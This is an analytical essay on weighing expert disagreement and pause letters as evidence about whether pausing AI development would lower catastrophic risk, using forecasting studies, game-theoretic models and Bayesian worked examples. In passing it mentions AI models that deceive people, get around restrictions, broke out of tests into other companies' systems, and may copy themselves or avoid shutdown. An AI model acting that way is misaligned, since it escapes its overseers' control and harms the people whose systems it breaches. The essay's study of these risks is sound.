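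If experts disagree only because they have different information, sharing it should bring them closer to agreement. But they could talk for months and hardly change their minds if they judge the same information differently.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that helps to tell these two situations apart. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the results.

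Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The team recruited them partly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts had also failed to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants in that tournament had never really encountered the arguments about extinction.

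This time the sceptics received a reading list and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The two sides debated in an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-to-one calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
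| The same question, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the danger after GPT-4's release, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research had come to seem more likely. That participant must have believed that slowing down would reduce the risk, but one anonymous forecaster's belief is weak evidence that it would.

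Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, though with gaps. A reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's shorter account, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on their opponents' list, that human survival would require many things to go right.

The participants and the research team also proposed about 250 questions, mostly ones that events would settle by 2030, and looked for those whose answers would most change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

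This is partly because a person's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose probability is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%.

The participants disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

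In Hall's terms, these people mostly differed as analysts. There were only eleven on each side, and they may have been more stubborn than other experts because they had chosen to represent one side in a debate. The debate also took place before AI models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems in 2026. Those incidents are much closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than anything that had happened by 2023, though breaking into a company is not the same as evading shutdown.

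An outsider can't solve the problem by averaging the two estimates, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%. Choosing between these methods means deciding how seriously to take an extremely low estimate. The choice may matter less for policy than for theory, since one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

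A larger study of public arguments about AI found a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if all the others were settled.

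| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and thinks there will be no second chance after a failure.

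The speakers often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none invented, but they did not check how the models classified disagreements. Podcast guests are also not a sample of experts. Still, two very different methods suggest that people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about how the world works. Neither study examined what a pause would do, so their results may not apply to that question.

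### Does a good argument make the speaker irrelevant?

If experts weigh the same evidence differently, an outsider might prefer to weigh it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) makes the best-known case for doing so. In its example, a listener gives a famous geologist's surprising claim about rocks a 90% chance of being true, but gives an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old delinquent only 10%. Once both speakers have presented full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist loses almost all of that advantage.

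A listener trusts a geologist's claim about rocks because geologists usually have good reasons for what they say about them. Once the listener knows the reasons, the speaker's profession adds little. In probability terms, the argument screens off the authority, meaning the claim is about as likely given the argument alone as given both the argument and the speaker. On the preemption view, the authority screens off the argument instead.

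Yudkowsky's principle applies only to listeners who can follow the technical case. He also accepted that authority always carries some weight, because a real expert is more likely to know about evidence the argument leaves out.

These conditions are demanding. Suppose a layperson is convinced by 90% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones, so their being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (90/60). An expert accepts 90% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones, so the expert's rejection has a ratio of one eighth (10/80). An argument starts with a 50% chance of being sound. If the layperson is convinced and the expert isn't, and their errors are unrelated, that chance falls to 16%. It would fall to 11% on the expert's rejection alone, so the layperson is right to count their own opinion, but it makes little difference.

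Intelligent readers can be poor judges of arguments outside their field. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit imaginary collisions between planets. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the critics did, and then so did the defenders' replies. A reader who notices that each side persuades them in turn has good reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced.

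A pause in AI development could plausibly give safety research time to catch up, and it could also plausibly lead to a sudden leap in the next models. Both could be true, and the overall effect depends on how large each one is, which a short argument can't establish. But an outsider can still notice when an argument for a pause takes Chinese cooperation for granted, or when an argument against one treats cooperation as impossible without giving a reason.

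Laypeople can also watch how an argument affects people with good judgement. A comment on the forecasting institute's shorter account suggested that people who predict a break with history have to argue at length, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another reader replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and one that fails to move superforecasters at all is probably not good enough. That seems right, though superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were usually settled within a year or two. Nobody yet knows how good their judgement is over many decades.

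### How modest should an outsider be?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about global risks, argues in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that people should pay almost no attention to the view they find most persuasive and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. He argues that a person's opinion deserves no extra weight just because it is theirs. If two people are equally well informed and clever, an impartial observer would give their opinions equal weight, and Lewis thinks each of them should do the same.

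Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book from the same year, argues against this kind of modesty. He asks whether the people in charge are rewarded for being right. An amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it, which corrects the price. But a central bank's governors don't grow rich when their country does, so they might keep making a costly mistake that outsiders can see. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had for years created too little money.

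The example is weaker than he thought. The Bank began to create far more money in 2013, but Japan's economy grew by only about 1% a year from then until 2019, and inflation stayed mostly below the Bank's target. He had also learned of the mistake from economists' blogs, so he was choosing between experts more than overruling them. His question about incentives is still useful, because an outsider can use it to decide which groups of experts to trust less without having to master their subject.

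Neither approach helps much in predicting the effects of a pause. There is no expert consensus for a modest outsider to follow, and it is hard to imagine what experts would agree on under ideal conditions when nobody has observed such a pause. Everyone involved does poorly on Yudkowsky's test, because no one loses a job or money for being wrong about what a pause would do. But knowing that experts have weak incentives to be right doesn't make an outsider any better informed. Someone who accepts both points should stay close to even odds, be ready to change that view, and be more suspicious of confident experts than of hesitant ones.

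Lewis's advice also has a drawback for the group, because if everyone adopts the consensus, nobody is left to notice when it is wrong. Lewis deals with this by distinguishing between the belief a person reaches by judging the arguments themselves and the belief they hold after also weighing other people's opinions.

### Independent impressions

Other writers call the first of these an independent impression, meaning what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. An all-things-considered belief also takes other people's opinions into account. An AI researcher might say, "My own impression is 80% that a pause would help, but many people I respect disagree, so overall I'm at 60%." The researcher should act on the 60%, but a colleague collecting opinions needs to hear the 80%.

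If people report only their all-things-considered beliefs, the same evidence gets counted more than once. Suppose three researchers begin at even odds. Ana has evidence that takes her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Ben and Chloe have no evidence of their own but trust Ana completely, so they also report 80%. A listener who treats the three reports as independent multiplies 4 by 4 by 4 and gets odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. If Ben and Chloe had reported their independent impressions, they would each have said 50%, and the listener would have reached 80%. Ana could make the same mistake if she took Ben and Chloe's agreement as confirmation.

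The forecasting study suggests that people concerned with AI risk pay close attention to each other. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those peers to have learned something new, not because they want to conform. That would be sensible for each person, but if a hundred people then sign a letter, a reader can't tell how many had a reason other than trust in their peers.

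In *Deferring* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes adopting a person's belief from going along with their decision. An employee can carry out a manager's plan while privately expecting it to fail, and a signatory can support an organiser's campaign without sharing the organiser's beliefs. Cotton-Barratt also warns that deferring to a well-chosen expert may go wrong if too little information passes between the two people. The expert may have given an offhand answer or answered a slightly different question. This is a serious problem with public letters, since a signature doesn't show how long the signatory thought about each claim.

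Signatories could add a sentence about where their belief came from. "I have watched models do my job" and "I trust the people who organised this" are both honest reasons for signing, but only the first gives a reader new information about AI.

### When does agreement amount to knowledge?

Sometimes experts do agree, and an outsider has to decide whether they agree because they know something. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation:

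- The experts mean the same thing by their claims and share standards of evidence.
- The agreement appears to rest on several kinds of evidence from different methods.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for example in their politics, nationality and employers.

When experts who use different methods and have different interests agree, a single faulty method or a shared interest is unlikely to explain it. They also need to mean the same thing, because signatories who all endorse "slowing down" but understand it differently agree only in words.

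Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, wrote *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) for people who can't assess the evidence themselves. She says they should consider whether a scientist has expertise in the relevant specialism, is honest and free of conflicts of interest, and behaves responsibly, for instance by submitting work to peer review and not repeating claims that others have refuted. They should then check whether the scientists who pass these tests agree. Anderson applied her criteria to climate change and argued that anyone with a basic education and internet access could do the same. Her criteria are similar to Goldman's for choosing between experts, but are easier to apply to a whole field.

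Climate science does well on both lists. Thermometers, satellites, ice cores and the physics of gases all support the conclusion that people are warming the planet, and scientists in rival countries accept it. They also work out where they agree through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a panel selects authors with a balance of disciplines and regions. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they express their uncertainty on a standard scale and may describe alternative interpretations. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

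The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes "broad scientific consensus" on safety a condition for lifting the ban it proposes. It doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree or who would decide. Even wide agreement among users that today's chatbots are safe would tell us little about superintelligence, so the consensus would have to rest on evidence about systems that the ban would prohibit.

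This test would be hard to pass under Miller's conditions. Participants in the forecasting study disagreed about whether long theoretical arguments are good evidence, so they didn't share the standards his first condition requires. Several kinds of evidence might become available, such as mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, studies of its inner workings and tests on weaker models. Diversity could be the hardest condition to meet, because the people with the best information would mostly work for companies that profit when the ban ends. Someone who read the statement carelessly would accept an agreement among these people, but it wouldn't meet Miller's conditions.

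Supporters of the ban intend the test to be demanding. They want developers to prove that superintelligence is safe, and the ban would stay in place until experts agreed that it was. This is a choice about who should bear the burden of proof. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be dangerous, because experts haven't reached a consensus on that either. The statement's test also doesn't depend on a consensus that a ban is good policy. Scientists could all agree that superintelligence isn't yet safe and still disagree about whether a ban could be enforced or would move the research somewhere worse.

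Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, wants the AI community to start building consensus deliberately, and he proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise the effort. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and Bommasani thinks no other institution has both the reputation and the ability to bring the field together. He wants the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, to keep to summarising the evidence, and he considers the governments' AI summits too political. For NeurIPS, he suggests three inexpensive trials: a permanent working group, a special track for policy papers, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

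Bommasani's first topics include which tests of AI models are valid and reliable enough for a law to rely on, and how to decide which models a law should cover. Experts disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good measure of risk. He leaves aside whether governments should regulate AI at all, because that depends more on ideology. These topics suit NeurIPS attendees, who know a lot about testing and training models. Their consensus about the overall effect of a pause would be worth much less, because few of them study governments or arms control. The AI industry also funds much of the conference and is well represented among its leaders, but Bommasani believes that rules on conflicts of interest could manage this.

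He expects people to object that AI researchers are too divided, and replies that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely. That comparison may be too hopeful, since climate scientists could keep measuring the same planet while they argued. He also cites a criticism that the IPCC, in seeking agreement, favours expected outcomes over extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus report might leave out the very risks that worry the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

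His other reply is more convincing. People who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to find it. The two sides in the forecasting study couldn't agree on the risk of extinction, but both thought it would be informative to test whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If scientists agreed in advance on what a system must do to pass such a test, they would at least know what they were disagreeing about once they had the results.

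## How far should a letter calling for a pause change a belief about what a pause would do?

A list of signatures is easiest to assess as evidence for a specific claim, such as "a six-month pause by the leading developers would lower the risk of catastrophe". The 2023 pause letter implies something like this, but hardly anyone has defended the claim in detail. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects essays on the subject. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter. The organisers still couldn't find anyone to argue for a six-month pause.

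The effect of a pause depends on whether developers comply, whether work moves to less careful developers, whether chips and ideas accumulate and cause a later jump in capabilities, whether safety researchers use the time well, and whether a pause makes later coordination easier. A reader can't estimate the effect by multiplying five probabilities, because a pause can fail in ways that affect risk differently. If developers ignore it, the risk stays roughly the same, but if a reckless rival takes the lead during the pause, the risk rises.

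### Would the developers stop?

The Future of Life Institute thought compliance was realistic because so few companies could train such large models. It also believed these companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, which a joint commitment would relieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly argues that a short American pause could work partly because most frontier AI development is in the US.

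Governments could also force companies to stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the US government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation by ordering companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

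*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But a few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. An executive who endorses a joint slowdown may simply want rivals to slow down. No leading lab adopted the pause in 2023, and the short interruptions at single companies in 2026 don't show that several rivals would stop together.

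Companies might also comply without changing their plans. Alexander reports that most people in the debate expected a lab to need more than six months to prepare for its next big training run anyway.

A pause that includes China would need inspections, though they might not have to catch most cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when two rival countries would keep to a mutual pause. In its example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both end up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan invented these values for illustration, so the example shows how deterrence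 could work but not whether China or the United States would comply.

### Would others catch up?

Nora Belrose, who wrote the debate's main essay against a pause, expected a pause to help the wrong people. She predicted that the least careful researchers would work remotely for labs in countries that hadn't paused, illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Alexander adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

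That answer was a guess, and recent estimates disagree. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States paused. On the first estimate, a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up its whole lead.

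Both estimates can start from the same lead, because they could differ only about copying. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, for instance by training on the outputs of the leader's models. Copying gets slower as the gap shrinks, since there is less left to copy. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, and both sides had been advancing at the same steady speed, Gan shows that

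catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The lead lasts twelve months if u is about 3.9, which means copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share directly. Even at 80%, the formula implies that a six-month halt would close more than two thirds of the capability gap.

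The AI Futures Project thinks an American pause could also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy or steal. If American companies used the time to improve their security, they might even have a longer lead over China when models become most dangerous.

Gan's model is fairly favourable to a one-sided pause. It gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses for twelve months and does safety research, and 27% if both do. These figures assume that the first country to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field ends the danger for both, perhaps by using it to defend against the other's systems. The results depend heavily on that assumption. If it is correct, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%. If each country's own development instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the same pause lowers the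 risk only to 79%.

For a pause of only six months, the new labs abroad that Belrose worries about seem a less serious problem than the erosion of the lead, because a new lab would need time to assemble the staff and chips that existing rivals already have.

### Would progress jump afterwards?

Chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause. When it ended, companies could use six months of improvements at once, which people in the field call an overhang. Alexander explains that this might be worse than no pause, because gradual progress lets developers find faults in fairly simple systems first, whereas a sudden jump could produce a system much more powerful than any they have seen.

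Past trends suggest how large the jump could be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Over six months, the two trends together would be equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much computing power (2 × 1.7). Developers would have made those gains without a pause, so the pause would squeeze some progress into a shorter time without adding to it.

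In Gan's second model, the extra speed can reduce risk. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI can outperform top experts at virtually every mental task. A lab that pauses for a year at the very start lowers its risk by 4.7 percentage points, even if it learns nothing from safety research. It spends the year with its least dangerous AI model, and then its larger stock of chips lets it move faster through the later, more dangerous stages. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab spends the year with a much more dangerous AI model.

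But Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger AI model depends on how big the step is, not on how fast the lab takes it. People who worry about an overhang think the opposite, and Gan acknowledges that faster progress after a pause could add risk if they are right. Gan's model therefore can't settle the dispute, and no real pause provides evidence on it either.

Scher and colleagues would deal with better methods by restricting research as well as training. Research restrictions suit a long halt backed by inspectors and laws, but the pause letter didn't ask for them, and governments could hardly set them up within six months.

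### What would safety researchers do with six months?

The Future of Life Institute hoped the racing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. It admitted that this and the other measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but thought a pause could help build the political will for them.

Belrose objected that researchers learn how to control AI by experimenting on advanced models. Belrose thought the theoretical work done before such models existed had misled the field. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early theory had been right and had anticipated later research. Several people in the debate preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers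 who wait may build a dangerous one before they pause.

Belrose's objection has weakened since 2023 because researchers would keep their existing models during a pause, and those models can now do some of the research. The Washington think tank IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The experiment covered only one problem, and a better score on it doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

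Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and Gan's results depend on this more than on almost anything else. With safety research as productive as the scenario assumes, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, the chance falls only to about 31%. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. For example, one proposal would make labs do their research with models that are nine months old. In that case, it raises the risk in Gan's scenario by 17 percentage points because the lab spends longer with dangerous models.

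Both of Gan's models take their central numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including the 75% risk and the one year China would need to catch up. The Project offered these numbers as examples and said it was highly uncertain about them. A reader who treated Gan's results as independent confirmation of the Project's views would be counting the same opinions twice.

### Would the next agreement be easier?

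The Future of Life Institute's favourite precedent for a pause is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Geneticists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on safety rules. The research then resumed and made enormous progress. The AI Futures Project thinks a modest early slowdown in AI would also set a precedent and teach governments and companies how to manage a stricter one. China might follow the American example.

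Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground. Belrose expected the decision to end a pause to become a partisan quarrel that had little to do with the state of safety research. Others disagreed about whether treaties work. Gerald Monroe thought the spread of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, while David Manheim pointed to arms treaties that succeeded and to the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

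These examples show that both outcomes are possible, but each side chose the cases that suited it. Asilomar resembles a short, voluntary pause more closely than the nuclear examples do. But the geneticists didn't have to hold back an industry that a large part of the stock market depended on.

A short agreement would also be easier to keep than a long one. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In the example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping after about 19 months. A six-month pause would end long before that. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

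Some staff at the AI Futures Project think beginning a strict slowdown now would clearly be good on balance, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. When well-informed supporters of pacing are that unsure, an outsider could reasonably start near 50% on the narrower claim about a six-month pause.

### What would 1,171 signatures add?

Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a claim about what a pause would do, then learns that 1,171 experts have signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. These numbers are illustrative.

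If the claim is true, 60% of experts believe it. If it is false, 40% do. The gap is small because nobody has had feedback on such a pause. Experts who believe the claim sign with a probability of 10%, and those who don't believe it sign with a probability of 7%, since many people sign for other reasons. An expert's chance of signing is then

- 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 7% = 8.8% if the claim is true
- 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 7% = 8.2% if the claim is false

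The likelihood ratio of one signature is 8.8/8.2, or about 1.07. By itself it moves the reader from 50% to about 52%.

If every signature were independent, the reader would multiply 1.07 by itself 1,171 times and reach odds of nearly 10³⁶ to 1. That is absurd for a policy nobody has tried, especially when each signature says so little about it. The mistake is to treat the signatures as independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between the experts' errors, the 1,171 names are worth about 3.3 independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.1 about 10. Raising the ratio to these powers gives

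- 1.07 to the power 3.3 = 1.26, which moves the reader to 56%
- 1.07 to the power 10 = 2.03, which moves the reader to 67%

(These use the unrounded ratio, 1.073.)

Raising the ratio to the power of the effective number of opinions is a rule of thumb. It is correct when the signers' errors are unrelated, so every signature counts in full, and when their errors are identical, so the whole list counts as one signature. Between these extremes it is approximate, as is the effective number itself.

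The calculation so far also leaves out everyone who didn't sign. An expert has a 91.2% chance of not signing if the claim is true and a 91.8% chance if it is false, so each non-signer has a likelihood ratio of 0.993. About eleven non-signers cancel one signer. The evidence is therefore neutral if about 8.5% of experts sign, and counts against the claim if fewer do. A list of 1,171 names would be neutral if about 13,800 experts could have signed, and slightly unfavourable if there were more.

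The silent experts' opinions overlap too. With a correlation of 0.1, even a very large pool of signers and non-signers counts as only about 10 independent opinions. The reader should reach 67% only if everybody in the pool signs. If half sign, the reader should reach about 58%. If 4% sign, the figure is about 49%, so a reader who takes the silent experts into account would hardly change their mind.

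### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. Like the first version of the calculation, it leaves out the silent experts, as if the 3.3 or 10 independent signers were the only people who could have signed.

| Change to the inputs | Ratio for one signature | 3.3 opinions | 10 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 56% | 67% |
| Experts judge well: 80% believe the claim if true, 20% if false | 1.24 | 67% | 89% |
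| Experts do no better than chance: 50% believe it either way | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Experts share a mistake: 40% believe it if true, 60% if false | 0.93 | 44% | 33% |
| Few people sign without believing: 10% of believers, 1% of others | 1.39 | 75% | 96% |
| Experts judge well and few sign without believing | 2.93 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| The letter is twice as popular: 20% of believers, 14% of others | 1.07 | 56% | 67% |
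| The reader starts at 20% instead of 50% | 1.07 | 24% | 34% |

The most important factors are how well the experts can judge the claim, how closely signing is linked to belief, and how many independent opinions the letter represents. If the experts' beliefs are unrelated to the truth, or their signatures are unrelated to their beliefs, the likelihood ratio is 1 regardless of how many people sign. The letter's popularity raises the neutral signing rate from 8.5% to 17% but doesn't change the ratio.

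A letter calling for a pause is probably weak evidence about what a pause would do. Experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of how rivals would respond, and early signatories of the 2023 letter often signed without expecting or even wanting a pause. There is also a real possibility that experts share a mistake, for instance if most of them misjudge how quickly China could catch up.

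### Claims that a letter supports better

The same method gives a different answer for the claim that advanced AI poses a serious danger. AI researchers are better placed to judge this claim because they see models deceive people, get around restrictions or break into other systems. They would also see some of the evidence against it, such as models that became more capable and stayed easy to control. Their evidence comes from several kinds of work, so their errors about the danger should overlap less than their errors about a pause. Whether researchers sign a warning is also closely linked to whether they believe in the danger.

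A low signing rate is weaker evidence against the claim that AI is dangerous than against the claim that a pause would help. Many people who agree that AI is dangerous refuse to sign a pause letter because they dislike the remedy. A letter could therefore make an undecided reader much more confident that there is a serious danger, though it would do less to show how large the danger is. It would have little effect on the confidence of a reader who already accepted the danger.

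Signing *Pacing the Frontier* comes close to endorsing the claim that tools to slow development are worth building, and signatories can believe that claim without knowing what a pause would do. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If those experts are right, the ability to pause is worth having even if the right time to use it never comes.

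This claim is partly a value judgment, since "worth building" depends on how people value safety, privacy and faster progress. Signatories can't make that judgment for anyone else. Many of them also know little about whether governments would misuse the tools. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the statement but commented that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

IFP assessed the letter's argument without relying on who had signed it. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving towards full automation of AI research, but judged that the danger of this, and the value of being able to slow it down, rest more on qualitative arguments. It still proposed 23 preparatory measures, including research into ways to verify what data centres are doing, chosen partly because they would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. Showing that a measure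 would be useful in that case is much easier than showing that a six-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe.

### Are invented numbers worse than no numbers?

Nobody should quote 56% as a finding, because it depends on a guess about what share of experts would believe a true claim about a pause. That share might be 60% or 80%, and the table shows that other defensible inputs lead almost anywhere from 33% to near-certainty.

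People who judge a letter without using numbers still rely on assumptions. Someone who is convinced because more than a thousand experts signed must be assuming that the experts can judge the claim, that they believe what they signed, and that they didn't all get the idea from the same place. Someone who dismisses the letter entirely must be assuming that at least one of these is false. Writing the assumptions down lets others challenge each one separately.

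It also shows which facts are worth collecting. An organiser could ask a random sample of signatories and non-signatories whether they expect a pause to lower the risk, and use the answers to replace the invented signing rates of 10% and 7% with real ones. Measuring how well experts predict policy effects is harder, but researchers could at least score their predictions about smaller events, such as whether a company keeps a promise to delay a model. Until someone does this, it is sensible to try several sets of inputs and check whether the conclusion holds. For the pause claim, the conclusion that a thousand names don't amount to proof holds in most rows of the table, and the exceptions require experts and signatories much more reliable than there is reason to expect.

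### Small shifts and high stakes

A small change in belief can still matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point if it works and raise it by one point if it backfires. If the chance that it works is 50%, the two effects cancel out on average. At 56%, a pause would lower the risk by an average of 0.12 points. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving almost ten million lives.

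This is a good reason not to ignore weak evidence, but the same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the silent experts move the reader to 49%, a pause would lose the equivalent of 1.6 million lives on average. High stakes magnify the effect of mistaken inputs as much as that of good evidence, so they can't justify treating the signatures as stronger evidence than they are.

A person can consistently support a pause while expecting it to fail. If a pause that works would remove three points of risk and one that backfires would add only one, they should favour it at any probability of success above 25%, leaving other drawbacks aside. Their belief about what a pause would do should depend on the evidence, but their decision to support one also depends on how much they stand to gain or lose.

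Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules to prevent much smaller dangers. The AI Futures Project gives the example of aviation, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The comparison is a strong reason to work hard to reduce the risk from AI, but it doesn't show which policies would reduce it. Scher and colleagues themselves think even a five-year halt might be too short.

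Stopping for too long may also be dangerous. In 2023, Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, disaster or severe decline within a century was more than 50% likely, for example from engineered diseases. This is one writer's guess, and it counts against a permanent ban much more than against a six-month pause. Alexander still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds considerably.

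High stakes also make better evidence more valuable. For a government considering a pause, a good estimate of how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models would be more useful than another thousand signatures, because it could show whether a six-month pause would use up half or all of the American lead.
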